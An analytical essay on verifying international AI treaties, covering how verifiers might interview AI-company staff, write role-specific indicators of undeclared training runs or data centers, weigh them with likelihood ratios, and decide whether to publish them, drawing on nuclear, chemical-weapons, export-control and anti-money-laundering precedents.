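A verifier could use both methods in one visit, and should probably ask first. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a car accident and then asked a question that mentioned a road sign. When the question named the sign the students had seen, 75% later chose the correct slide, compared with 41% when it named a different sign. An engineer knows her own work better than a student remembers a slide, so the effect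 would probably be smaller. But an official document could still change her memory of details such as a start date or a chip count.

### Whom to ask in a company of 100,000

Amazon's cloud division and the chip manufacturer TSMC each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sending everyone to the verifier would be especially impractical at companies of this size. They suggest sending mainly the most relevant employees, which would reduce coverage somewhat.

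How much this matters depends on how well the verifier can tell who is relevant. Suppose ten people in a company of 100,000 know a fact that contradicts a declaration, each would mention it if asked, and the verifier can interview 2,000 people a year. If it chooses them at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If it can narrow the choice to 5,000 people in the right jobs, and all ten are among them, the chance is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. If it picks the wrong jobs, the chance is zero, which is a reason to choose some interviewees at random.

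The company also supplies the list of staff and may leave people out or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier compare the list with publications and social media, test whether people have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the claimed number of staff is normal for the work. They add that members of an incomplete or false group could report the deception. These checks should work well for researchers who publish, but less well for electricians and cluster operators, who leave few public traces. To help find missing staff, a verifier could ask everyone interviewed whom they work with and note anyone who is named repeatedly but never appears for an interview.

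### Loyal, coached and frightened witnesses

Harack and colleagues are much more skeptical of relying on staff. Interviews work only if interviewees know something relevant and want to reveal it, and a state can usually keep witnesses of a violation away from the verifier or ensure their loyalty. Harack's team also expects states would never accept a robust interview scheme where the stakes are high, because a single slip might reveal a military secret. They assume whistleblower programs can help in relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

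Loyalty is mainly a problem with accomplices. If a company coaches an unwitting engineer to say "16-bit", it shows her that the number format matters and makes her a witness to a lie. A more careful company would mislead its staff instead, perhaps with a dashboard that shows the wrong chip count. Lie detectors wouldn't catch this, because the staff would believe what they said. Scher would sponsor research into lie detection for people likely to know of covert projects, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

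Restricted access is harder to overcome. If a state keeps an entire team out of its records and away from the verifier, the verifier can't question its members, however well it chooses its questions. Baker and colleagues concede that an inspected party might compartmentalize the work well enough, and have loyal enough staff, that every accomplice would lie.

Baker and colleagues would have many employees make routine visits of equal length to the verifier, to hide who has reported something. Harack and colleagues reply that a state can threaten employees or their families in private, and that employees may believe it will find out who talked or punish everyone who could have. They mention permanent sanctuary in a third country for the employee and her family as one possible remedy.

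An employee who innocently answers a question about number formats has less to fear beforehand than a deliberate whistleblower, but she may be in just as much danger afterwards, though she never chose the risk. The verifier should at least tell staff that it uses their answers to check compliance. Negotiators should also make clear that she counts as a whistleblower. The draft protects people who in good faith provide credible information concerning violations, which ought to include her, but a hostile employer could argue that she never meant to report anything.

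One safeguard for trade secrets makes the pressure worse. Baker and colleagues want the two sides to agree on what the verifier may ask, so that the company can learn from its employees whether an interviewer pressed them for secrets. But a manager who may ask employees what the interviewer wanted to know can easily also ask what they answered. The agreement could instead let employees complain about improper questions to a joint body, so that they wouldn't have to discuss the interview with their manager.

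Interviews, rewards and anonymous channels all have long track records in other fields. The reading room, the checks on staff lists and the single-bit tally are still only proposals for AI agreements. A company could test the reading room at little cost, without any treaty, by planting errors in mock declarations and counting how many its engineers find.

### What earlier inspectors learned from staff

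Fact-based interviews are already part of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher notes, gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel. Under its verification annex, the interviews are meant to establish relevant facts, and the inspected state can object to questions it considers irrelevant. The state's representatives are in the room, which limits what a nervous employee will say. Scher and Thiergart propose holding AI interviews in neutral places with guarantees of safety. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from the interviewer but not from the home state.

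Nuclear inspectors use interviews to supplement other checks. Under a model protocol that the International Atomic Energy Agency approved in 1997, its inspectors can visit sites to look for undeclared nuclear material and, as Scher and colleagues note, may interview the operators there. The inspectors can also take samples and examine records, so they don't have to rely on what operators tell them.

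In Iraq in the 1990s, weapons inspectors learned more from plain facts than from testimony. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programs, and set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect them. Iraqi officials denied that the country had ever produced biological weapons. According to UNSCOM's 1995 reports to the Security Council, inspectors established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient that laboratories use to grow bacteria. The officials said it was for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries.

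Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The clerks who recorded the sales and the hospitals' consumption did not need to know anything about weapons for their figures to be useful. The officials whom inspectors questioned did know, but they had kept to the cover story. Iraq admitted to filling weapons with the agents only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programs, defected that August.

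When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, a new Security Council resolution gave them the right to interview people in private. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the Council in March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of the weapons many governments had suspected Iraq of hiding. People had reasons to avoid a private interview even when there was little to conceal, so a verifier should be wary of treating a refusal as evidence of a breach.

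The case of Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm, shows what unwitting staff may notice. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. The firm had made the parts, but said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant who supervised the work, had always taken back his technical drawings, saying he had to protect trade secrets. When he left, he took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file. This behavior was odd, but trade secrecy was a believable explanation, as it would be at an AI company. Inspectors had no reason to visit the firm, but a routine interview about who kept the drawings might have revealed the pattern earlier.

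## Writing indicators that a particular employee could use

Scomi's staff saw a consultant take back his drawings but had no reason to connect this with a weapons program. An indicator, a sign that is more common in breaches than in lawful work, gives employees such a reason. Writing a useful indicator requires knowing as much about lawful work as about breaches.

### From a breach to something one person would see

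Whoever writes the indicators starts from a breach, described in enough detail to show what traces it would leave. Wasil and colleagues organize their verification methods around two violations, unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. These categories are too broad for writing indicators, because an unreported training run in a declared data center leaves different traces from the same run in a hidden building, and different people see those traces.

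Suppose a company trains a model in a declared data center without reporting the run, and tells the verifier that the chips are doing inference for customers. The person writing the indicators then lists what this breach makes more likely: engineers prepare a training dataset; the chips stay busy at night, when most customers are asleep; the finance department records a large computing cost with no matching sales; executives discuss a model that appears in no product plan; and someone writes a false description of the work.

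The author then picks a role and removes any sign that person wouldn't come across in ordinary work. A cluster operator sees the chips and the job's label. She doesn't attend the executives' meetings, and asking her to find out about them would be asking her to spy. She could notice that a job labeled as customer inference runs at the same high load day and night for weeks.

Finally, the author asks how often lawful work fits the description. Some customers send large batches of documents to process overnight. The company may be generating synthetic data, which is also inference. An engineer may have copied the settings of an old job and left the old label on it. The operator could count such cases among last year's jobs. If one lawful job in five fits the description, the author should narrow the indicator or drop it. The author could narrow it by adding that the label stays wrong after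 someone has pointed it out, because people usually correct an honest mistake. That version only suits workplaces where an operator can mention a wrong label without drawing attention to herself.

The sign in this example is a mismatch between the work and its official description. Mismatches are useful indicators for most roles because a violator who hides a project usually has to describe it falsely to somebody. Fraud is similar. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that only 11% involved no concealment and that the most common concealment method was creating false paper documents (39%). An employee can notice a mismatch without knowing any FLOP threshold, and a list of mismatches gives a violator little technical help.

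The table gives ten general examples. Nobody has measured how often any of them occurs, and the innocent explanations listed are guesses at the most common ones.

| Role | What this person might notice | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | The code in use isn't the version the company submitted for approval | A small bug fix since the submission |
| Cluster operator | A job labeled as inference behaves like training | Someone copied the settings of an old job |
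| Data engineer | The dataset is far larger than the project's description calls for | The team collects extra data and filters it later |
| Applied researcher | The team tests its "medical" model mostly on general skills | Routine checks that training hasn't damaged other abilities |
| Maintenance technician | A hall that the site plan shows as empty needs full cooling | The plan is out of date |
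| Electrician | A building described as a warehouse has the power supply of a data center | The owner is preparing it for a future tenant |
| Driver | Servers go to an address that isn't on the delivery papers | A last-minute change of loading dock |
| Chip seller's account manager | A customer's stated business doesn't need so many chips | The customer resells them or rents out computing power |
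| Accounts clerk | Computing bills keep arriving for a project that has officially ended | Late invoices or an old budget code |
| Compliance lawyer | The engineers named in a declaration have never seen it | Someone summarized their notes to save them time |

Each indicator should come with its innocent explanation, because employees can often check it. The accounts clerk can wait a month to see whether the late invoices stop. The driver can ask at the gate which dock to use. Each employee needs only the one or two indicators that fit their job, and a short list is easier to remember.

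### How far one sign should raise suspicion

Innocent explanations matter because most projects are probably compliant. Suppose 1% of projects breach the agreement, and a sign appears in 60% of breaching projects and 3% of compliant ones. Among 10,000 projects, 60 of the 100 breaching projects would show the sign, as would 297 of the 9,900 compliant ones. About 17% of the projects with the sign (60 of 357) would be in breach.

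If the sign instead appears in 20% of compliant projects, and still in the same share of breaches, 1,980 compliant projects show it. Only 60 of the 2,040 projects with the sign are then breaches, or about 3%, which makes the sign nearly useless.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of breaches with the sign ÷ share of compliant projects with it)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. For the better sign it is 60 ÷ 3 = 20, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 20 to 99, a 17% probability of a breach. For the worse sign it is 3. If a project shows two independent signs of the better kind, the odds rise twentyfold twice, to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%.

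An author who wants to improve an indicator should usually start by making the sign less common in innocent cases. Halving its rate in those cases from 3% to 1.5% raises the probability that the sign indicates a breach from 17% to 29%. Making the sign appear in every breach, instead of 60% of them, raises that probability only to 25%.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, which is for the verifier to judge. If a site already has a 10% chance of hiding a breach, the better sign raises that probability to 69%. If only one project in a thousand hides a breach, the same sign raises the probability to 2%. An employee who knows only the sign therefore can't tell how alarming it is, and a list of indicators shouldn't require her to. Even at a probability of 17%, five out of six projects with the sign are compliant, so the proper response is a quiet check of the records rather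 than an accusation.

When the sign is absent, the probability of a breach falls from 1% to about 0.4%. That is somewhat reassuring, but 40 of the 100 breaches never show the sign, so managers shouldn't treat a list with nothing ticked as proof of compliance.

Companies could measure how often each sign appears in innocent projects today, without a treaty. Reviewing 100 past projects would be enough to distinguish a sign that appears in about 3% of them from one that appears in about 20%. The share of breaches with the sign is harder to estimate because there are no known breaches to count. Wasil and colleagues recommend red-teaming exercises, in which people play the violator and look for ways around verification. The organizers could also record which signs the players left behind, though players may be more careless than a state with a great deal at stake.

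### Signs that come together

The 80% figure for two signs assumes that no single innocent cause produces both, but in practice one often does. Suppose a company rushes to launch a product. Engineers reuse old job labels, and technicians move servers into a new hall before anyone updates the site plan. The operator and the maintenance technician then each see a mismatch, and both have the same innocent cause.

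Suppose the rates are the same as before, except that half of the 297 compliant projects with the first sign also have the second. About 149 compliant projects then show both signs. If 60% of the 60 breaches with the first sign also show the second, 36 breaches show both. The probability that a project with both signs is a breach is therefore 36 in 185, or about 20%, which is hardly more than with the first sign alone.

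A verifier learns more from two signs when their innocent explanations are different. If the work is honest, a wrong delivery address and a dataset of the wrong size are largely unrelated, because the trucking company's mistakes don't affect the data team. People choosing indicators for different departments can compare the innocent explanations and avoid pairs that a single reorganization or deadline would explain.

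Secrecy is a weak sign of a breach, though it is the one employees are most likely to think of first. AI companies also hide lawful projects from rivals and, as with OpenAI's "tenting", from many of their own staff. If 90% of breaches are secret projects but 60% of lawful frontier projects are too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and secrecy raises a 1% probability of a breach to about 1.5%. A single decision to protect a product may also explain both the secrecy and many other signs, such as vague job labels, locked rooms and colleagues who won't discuss their work.

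Secrecy is more informative when protecting trade secrets doesn't explain it. Companies keep secrets from competitors, but they have little commercial reason to keep a project from the lawyer who must declare it, or to tell staff to hide a document from an inspector who is entitled to see it. At Scomi, trade secrecy could explain the missing drawings but not the missing personnel file. An indicator should therefore include who the information is being hidden from and whether that person would normally have it.

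### How nuclear inspectors, exporters and banks choose their signs

The International Atomic Energy Agency has the most systematic list of indicators. The list is in its Physical Model, an internal encyclopedia of the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps that includes enriching uranium and making fuel. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains that the encyclopedia has a volume for each step, with chapters for the different ways of carrying it out. It lists the equipment, materials and techniques that would indicate each process. Agency staff and consultants rate each indicator strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to its step in the cycle. Analysts use the lists to check whether a state's declarations fit what inspectors and other sources report.

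These ratings correspond roughly to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, since a specific indicator rarely appears for other reasons. They come from expert judgment, not counts. Reed and Feldman would add a rating for how necessary an indicator is, which corresponds to the numerator. Builders can make gas centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or carbon fiber, so a centrifuge plant may have no trace of one of them. Another rating would mark indicators that always deserve attention. Uranium hexafluoride appears in several steps, so it is a poor guide to which step is under way, but inspectors would always want to know about it.

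The two also want to organize the lists by phase of operation. A filament winding machine makes parts for centrifuges, so it belongs in a workshop and not on the operating floor of an enrichment plant. AI indicators also need to specify when and where they apply. For example, racks of idle chips are normal in the weeks before a data center opens but would be odd a year later.

The Physical Model's method carries over to AI better than its contents. Few businesses outside the nuclear industry have a use for uranium hexafluoride, whereas lawful and unlawful training runs use identical chips. Strong indicators for AI will therefore seldom be objects alone, and more often contradictions between an object and a document. The Physical Model is also a tool for analysts and inspectors, who can combine many weak indicators with declarations and trade records in a way that a plant worker or data center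 technician can't. Experts drafted it in the late 1990s and revised some volumes in the following decade. A list for AI would be badly out of date if it were revised that slowly.

Export-control officials write for people outside government, so their lists are a closer model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces limits on exporting AI chips to China and some other countries, and its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is addressed to companies that sell those chips. The guidance adds eleven red flags to the bureau's older general list, and many are mismatches of the kind in the table above. In one, the data center due to receive the chips can't confirm that it has the power, cooling or space to run them. In another, the recipient is a mail center or a freight company, which would have no use for a large quantity of AI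 servers.

Under one of the flags, a customer with a home address and no other location for the chips is suspicious only if the quantity is too large for personal use. This is the narrowing step described earlier, and it takes only one sentence to exclude an innocent case. Other flags have no such limit. One covers every customer who received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Many honest companies first bought AI chips in the boom that followed ChatGPT's release a month later, so this flag by itself is probably a poor way to tell smugglers from other new customers. BIS doesn't estimate how often any flag appears in honest sales.

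An exporter can also do things that an employee can't. BIS recommends asking the data center for a written statement that it can run the servers, visiting the site, and looking more closely at any facility of 10 megawatts or more. The exporter can refuse the sale if the answers are unsatisfactory. An electrician who asked her employer for a written statement about the building's purpose would mostly reveal that she was suspicious.

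The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also notes that ignoring a red flag may count as evidence that an exporter had "reason to know" of a violation, and BIS forbids exporters to deliberately avoid learning about problems. This duty is reasonable for a company that profits from the sale and can employ compliance staff. If a treaty placed the same duty on technicians, they would have good reason to report everything.

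US banks report transactions under both an exact rule and a vaguer one, as Takáts (2006) describes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000. This rule is easy to apply, but criminals can easily avoid it by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. Since 1996, banks have also had to report anything they find suspicious, such as several deposits just below $10,000. Lawmakers deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't rely on simple rules to avoid being reported, and so that banks would keep studying how laundering is done.

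A series of training runs that all stop just below 10²² FLOP would be the AI counterpart of those deposits. But such a series might also be common in compliant labs, because honest researchers would keep their experiments below the reporting limit to avoid paperwork and a wait for inspectors.

### Whether training and lists improve detection

The ACFE survey is the largest source on how organizations discover wrongdoing by insiders. Between July and September 2025, the association asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. This is good evidence that staff notice things auditors miss.

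The evidence on training is weaker than ACFE presents it. ACFE reports that employees whose organizations offered fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% hadn't. But 67% of the organizations in the survey trained their employees, so about two-thirds of the tips would have come from trained people even if training had no effect. Allowing for that, organizations with training got about 1.2 times as many employee tips per case as those without it.

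Even that difference may have other causes. Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 77% offered training and 85% had a hotline, compared with 25% and 24% of smaller ones, so some of the extra tips may be due to the hotlines. The same problem affects the finding that frauds lasted a median of 12 months where employees had training and 15 months where they didn't. The survey also can't show how many frauds trained employees overlooked, because it includes only frauds that eventually came to light.

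ACFE's survey asked about 20 behavioral red flags, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). A likelihood ratio also requires the rate among honest colleagues, which the survey didn't ask about. Many of them also have money trouble or a difficult temper. If half of them showed at least one of the 20, the likelihood ratio would be 1.7, and a red flag would raise a 1% suspicion to 1.7%. The examiners who answered the survey also knew who was guilty, which makes odd behavior easier to remember.

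Behavioral signs would work even less well for an AI treaty than for fraud. A fraudster steals from an employer, who wants to hear about it, and spends the money. In a treaty breach, the employer may be the violator, and the engineers who carry it out may be ordinary people on ordinary salaries. Lists of indicators for AI staff should describe the work rather than the people doing it, which would also make the lists harder to use against unpopular colleagues.

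Reports based on judgment sometimes expose serious crimes. Wasil and colleagues cite a suspicious activity report that a bank filed in the early 2010s. It led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, to several arrests and to the seizure of more than $100 million. This example doesn't show how many useless reports investigators read for each useful one.

### When people report too much

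Takáts built a mathematical model to explain how more reports can contain less information. In the model, a bank sees either a high or a low signal about each transaction. A high signal means laundering is more likely, but the bank is never certain. The bank can report the transaction or not, but it can't convey how suspicious the transaction looked. The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether it has a report, and it fines the bank only if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report. The only burden a needless report puts on the bank is the work of filing it.

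The bank will report even a transaction that looks innocent if

β × I × F > c,

where β is the chance that such a transaction is laundering after all, I is the chance that the government would discover this without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Suppose β is 0.1%, I is 5% and a report costs $50. The bank then does best to report everything once the fine exceeds $1 million. At that point a report tells the government nothing, because every transaction has one. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In the model, raising fines from a low level first increases prosecutions, because banks start to pay attention, and eventually reduces them to where they began.

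US data from the period fit this account. Fines by FinCEN, the Treasury agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable. These data don't prove that the extra reports caused the decline, because they are national totals and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

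Anti-money-laundering regulators tried to reduce useless reports by relying less on fixed lists. According to *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), US and European authorities moved between 2007 and 2010 from standardized criteria to a system in which banks judge the risk themselves, using what they know about each customer. The paper studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, just after Italy made the change, and concluded that false alarms probably increased while missed cases fell. The fall in missed cases comes from the paper's model, because undetected laundering can't be counted. The paper's measure of how readily banks report is also built partly from the number of reports, which weakens the statistical test.

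Other Italian evidence is more encouraging. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they didn't, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, including more of the high-risk ones that investigators value. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to follow-up, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. This design is stronger than comparing national totals, although the team worked for the Bank of Italy and was partly assessing the Bank's own inspections. The two Italian results are compatible, because useful and useless reports can increase together.

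The style of supervision may matter as much as its strictness. After the move to risk-based reporting, Dutch banks filed fewer and better reports, while US banks filed more and the quality fell. Gara and colleagues link the difference to Dutch supervisors' preference for educating banks over punishing them. US officials have since moved in a similar direction. When FinCEN proposed new rules in April 2026, Treasury officials complained that banks are too often judged by how many policies and reports they produce under the existing system, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

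An employee at an AI company has nearly the opposite incentives from a bank. She usually faces no fine for staying silent, and reporting may end her career, so voluntary reporting under a treaty is more likely to produce too few reports than too many. Takáts's suggestion of charging a fee for each report would be a mistake here, since the risk to her career already discourages reporting. His warning about excessive reporting would apply, however, if negotiators made it an offense to overlook an indicator, or if they fined companies for every sign that an employee failed to pass on. Companies would then tell staff to report any mismatch at all, and a company with something to hide would benefit because the important reports would be harder to find among the rest.

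His model also depends on reports conveying only that somebody was suspicious. But an employee can give the verifier most of what it needs to judge the sign for itself by writing that the label read "inference", that the load never dropped at night, and that nobody corrected the label when she asked.

None of these studies compares people who had a list of indicators with similar people who had none. An AI company could run that comparison by planting errors, as in the suggested test of the reading room, and giving the list to half of the reviewers. It would have to count the clean projects that reviewers flagged as well as the mismatches they found. If the list raised detection from 30% to 60% but also raised false alarms from 3% to 20%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 10 to 3, so each flag would be much weaker evidence of a breach.

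## Whether verifiers should publish their indicators

If a verifier keeps its indicators secret, most witnesses will never learn them. But a list that thousands of employees have will soon reach anyone planning a breach, so publishing the indicators also helps violators hide the signs. Nuclear disarmament researchers have argued about a similar choice since the 1950s.

### Inspection by the people

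In the late 1950s, Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn separately proposed that citizens report their own governments' breaches of arms control agreements to an international authority. The idea became known as "inspection by the people", and its supporters mostly worried about whether people would dare to report. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted the United Nations to offer rewards and asylum. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested that the accused government pay a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which it would get back if the information proved wrong.

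Some evidence suggested that people would be willing to report violations. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) cites a 1958 poll in six countries, in which at least half of the respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. The figure was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else. Saying this to a pollster is easier than reporting a violation, and the figures don't show whether respondents would have recognized a secret weapons program if they had worked in one.

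Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, listed people's ability to recognize a violation as one of the conditions for a successful reporting system. Earlier advocates had largely taken this for granted. They had argued that a V-2 rocket has more than 80,000 parts, so a violator couldn't keep every potential informant out of the factories. Portnoy asked how many of the workers making those parts would know what they were contributing to. Building on a suggestion by Melman, he proposed that the authority advertise in technical journals the activities that indicate a violation, such as running certain machines or making material to certain dimensions and strengths. With such a list, a machinist could spot an indicator by checking a dimension, without understanding the weapon. Portnoy's advertisements are the closest precedent for a public guide to AI indicators, though AI chips look the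 same whether or not their use is lawful.

Interest faded during the Cold War. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, revived the idea in the early 1990s under the name "societal verification". He wanted a clause in a nuclear disarmament treaty, and matching national laws, that would make reporting a citizen's right and duty, so that it would no longer count as treason. He expected this to take a considerable educational effort, including frequent television and newspaper advertisements, but the education he described was mainly about loyalty to humanity and how to contact the authority.

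To recognize violations, he relied more on organizations of scientists, who would watch for "give-aways" such as experts who changed jobs or stopped publishing, and projects that hired more young engineers than their declared purpose warranted. These signs would not work well for AI today, because companies doing nothing wrong also recruit heavily and keep much of their research private.

*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by a working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, gave "societal verification" a different meaning. States would use information people already generate, such as photographs on social media, without "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies". A resident who posts a picture of a new building doesn't need to recognize anything, because analysts work out what the building is for and governments decide whether it breaks the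 treaty. The group wanted researchers to identify key indicators for searching such data, and ways to detect when someone fakes data because they know analysts are watching. The risk of faked data is a good reason to keep the analysts' indicators secret. This approach is of little help in detecting an AI training run, because nobody takes photographs of one.

Critics of societal verification object to who does it and whose interests it serves. In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (2022), Al-Sayed argues that states have co-opted some of today's prominent efforts to serve US and Western interests, and that these efforts do little to reduce nuclear danger. In *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe a "selective gaze" in which analysts, most of them in the United States and Western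 Europe, study countries that their governments already distrust and treat anything hidden there as suspicious.

The three would instead have communities affected by nuclear weapons work, from mining to waste disposal, decide for themselves which indicators to look for, though they propose this only as a speculative exercise. It assumes that people close to a site can recognize things that outsiders miss, which is plausible. Glaser and Mian had also proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but the states that negotiated the treaty in 2017 didn't agree to it.

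### The case for publishing

Verifiers can privately brief employees at declared data centers, but not the staff of a site they don't know about. An electrician at a hidden data center will learn the indicators only if they are public.

A guide given to all staff wouldn't stay secret. Suppose the verifier gave a confidential guide to the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies, and each had one chance in a thousand of passing it on. The chance that nobody did would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. A state that wanted the guide could also order an employee to hand it over. The violator would then have a guide that honest workers at the hidden site had never seen.

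Publication also shows employees that they are allowed to report. Someone who acts on a private hint from foreign inspectors may look like a spy, even to herself, but it is harder to call her one if her own government has signed the guide. Bohn wanted arms control agreements to oblige governments to publicize the rules, and to treat failure to do so as a major violation. A verifier could check this by looking for the notice on the data center's wall or trying to open the web page from inside the country. Portnoy suggested a similar check on the mail. The authority would post test letters to itself from around each country and treat missing ones as evidence of a violation. A notice on the wall is better than a web page because a state can record who opens the page but not who glances at the notice.

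Publishing also lets people who know the work correct the guide's mistakes. Harack and colleagues recommend building verification hardware and software in the open where possible, perhaps with rewards for people who find flaws. The same reasoning applies to a list of signs. For example, cluster operators would know if one lawful job in five carried a wrong label, but the verifier's lawyers probably wouldn't. Outsiders could also test a public list for the bias that Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe, by checking whether its signs would flag compliant American and Chinese companies equally often.

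Finally, hiding a listed sign can slow the violator down. Suppose the guide says that customer inference usually slows at night and training doesn't. A company that passes off a training run as inference could respond by halving its chips' load for eight hours each night. That wastes a sixth of its computing power, so a 14-day run takes almost 17 days. Someone also has to program the slowdown, and that person has reason to ask what it is for.

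Portnoy also thought that the publicity would undermine the cooperation that a large violation needs and confuse officials about their government's real policy. That may be optimistic, since Ken Alibek knew about the ban on biological weapons and still worked for Biopreparat.

### How much a violator would have to hide

The most obvious objection to publishing is that violators will read the guide and hide what it lists. Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much they can hide.

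Suppose an employee who comes across a breach has a 5% chance of recognizing it without a guide and a 30% chance with one. If violators suppress a share *s* of the listed signs, and recognition falls in proportion, the chance with the guide is 30% × (1 − *s*). Publication still helps as long as

*s* < 1 − 5/30 ≈ 83%.

If violators hid half of the signs, for example, staff would recognize 15% of breaches, three times as many as without the guide.

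The threshold depends on how many breaches staff recognize without a guide. If they already recognized 20%, and the guide again raised this to 30%, publication would backfire once violators could hide more than a third of the signs. A guide is therefore most useful for breaches that staff rarely recognize, such as a training run that nobody reported. Publishing the signs of a large undeclared data center would help less, because many workers would find one suspicious anyway.

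The test is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody would recognize a breach if violators hid every listed sign. The 5% who recognize one without a guide may rely on things that no guide mentions, such as a colleague's confession. If hiding the listed signs doesn't affect those people, publication can't make recognition worse.

Violators would hide some signs even without a published list, so only the extra hiding that publication causes should count against it. A capable state can work out many of the signs from the treaty and published research on verification, and secrecy doesn't protect a list for long if a diligent outsider can reconstruct it. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper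 published similar information.

In another respect the test is too optimistic, because the verifier's own analysts may rely on the same signs. Suppose the signs give analysts a separate 20% chance of catching the breach, and every employee who recognizes it reports it. Without publication, the chance that either the employee or the analysts catch it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. If the verifier publishes the guide and violators hide half of the signs, the chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or 23.5%. The break-even share of hidden signs falls from 83% to about 49%.

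This suggests publishing only part of the list. The verifier has little to lose by publishing signs that only staff can see, such as a wrong job label, because it can't use them without the staff. It should keep secret the signs its analysts can find on their own, for instance in power use or purchasing records.

The test also leaves out false alarms and any breach that a state never attempts because the guide makes it look too risky. The percentages are invented, but a verifier could estimate *s* by having two teams plan the same mock breach, with only one team given the guide. The organizers would record how many listed signs each team left behind and how much time and how many extra people the hiding took.

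### False alarms, staged signs and unlisted acts

A public guide reaches many people who work on lawful projects. Suppose 3% of employees at compliant companies come across a listed sign each year and a tenth of those report it. The 5,000 technical staff at AI companies would send 15 mistaken reports a year, which a small office could check. The million or so people at chip companies and their suppliers would send 3,000. The verifier could therefore publish a fuller list for AI companies and only the most specific signs for the supply chain.

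International bodies have coped with many unfounded complaints before. Portnoy notes that the European Commission of Human Rights received more than 4,600 applications between 1953 and 1970. It rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment, and sent only about 18 cases to a court or a committee of ministers. But that was fewer than 300 applications a year, and most applicants were complaining about something that had happened to them, whereas an engineer who reports a strange job label may not know whether anything is wrong.

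Some false reports would be deliberate. A company might want inspectors to disrupt a rival, and a violator might want to overwhelm the verifier with worthless reports. Both Portnoy and Rotblat foresaw the second tactic. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports and considered penalties for deliberately false ones. Under an AI treaty, ignoring anonymous reports would silence many of the frightened employees the verifier most needs to hear from.

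A better defense is to leave some details out of the guide. Police often withhold facts about a crime so they can tell a real confession from an invented one. Suppose half of genuine reports mention an unpublished trace of a breach, and only 5% of invented reports do. If genuine and invented reports are equally common, a report that mentions the trace is ten times as likely to be genuine as invented. Withholding details works less well against someone with access to the site, who can plant a real mislabeled job for an honest colleague to find. In that case the verifier has to rely on checking the records before it accuses anyone.

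The remaining objection is that people may treat whatever the guide leaves out as permitted. A manager could tell a worried engineer that her concern "isn't on the list", and she might conclude that the work is allowed. The guide should therefore state that its signs are only examples and that the treaty determines what counts as a breach. It could end with a general question, such as whether the official description of the work matches what the reader sees.

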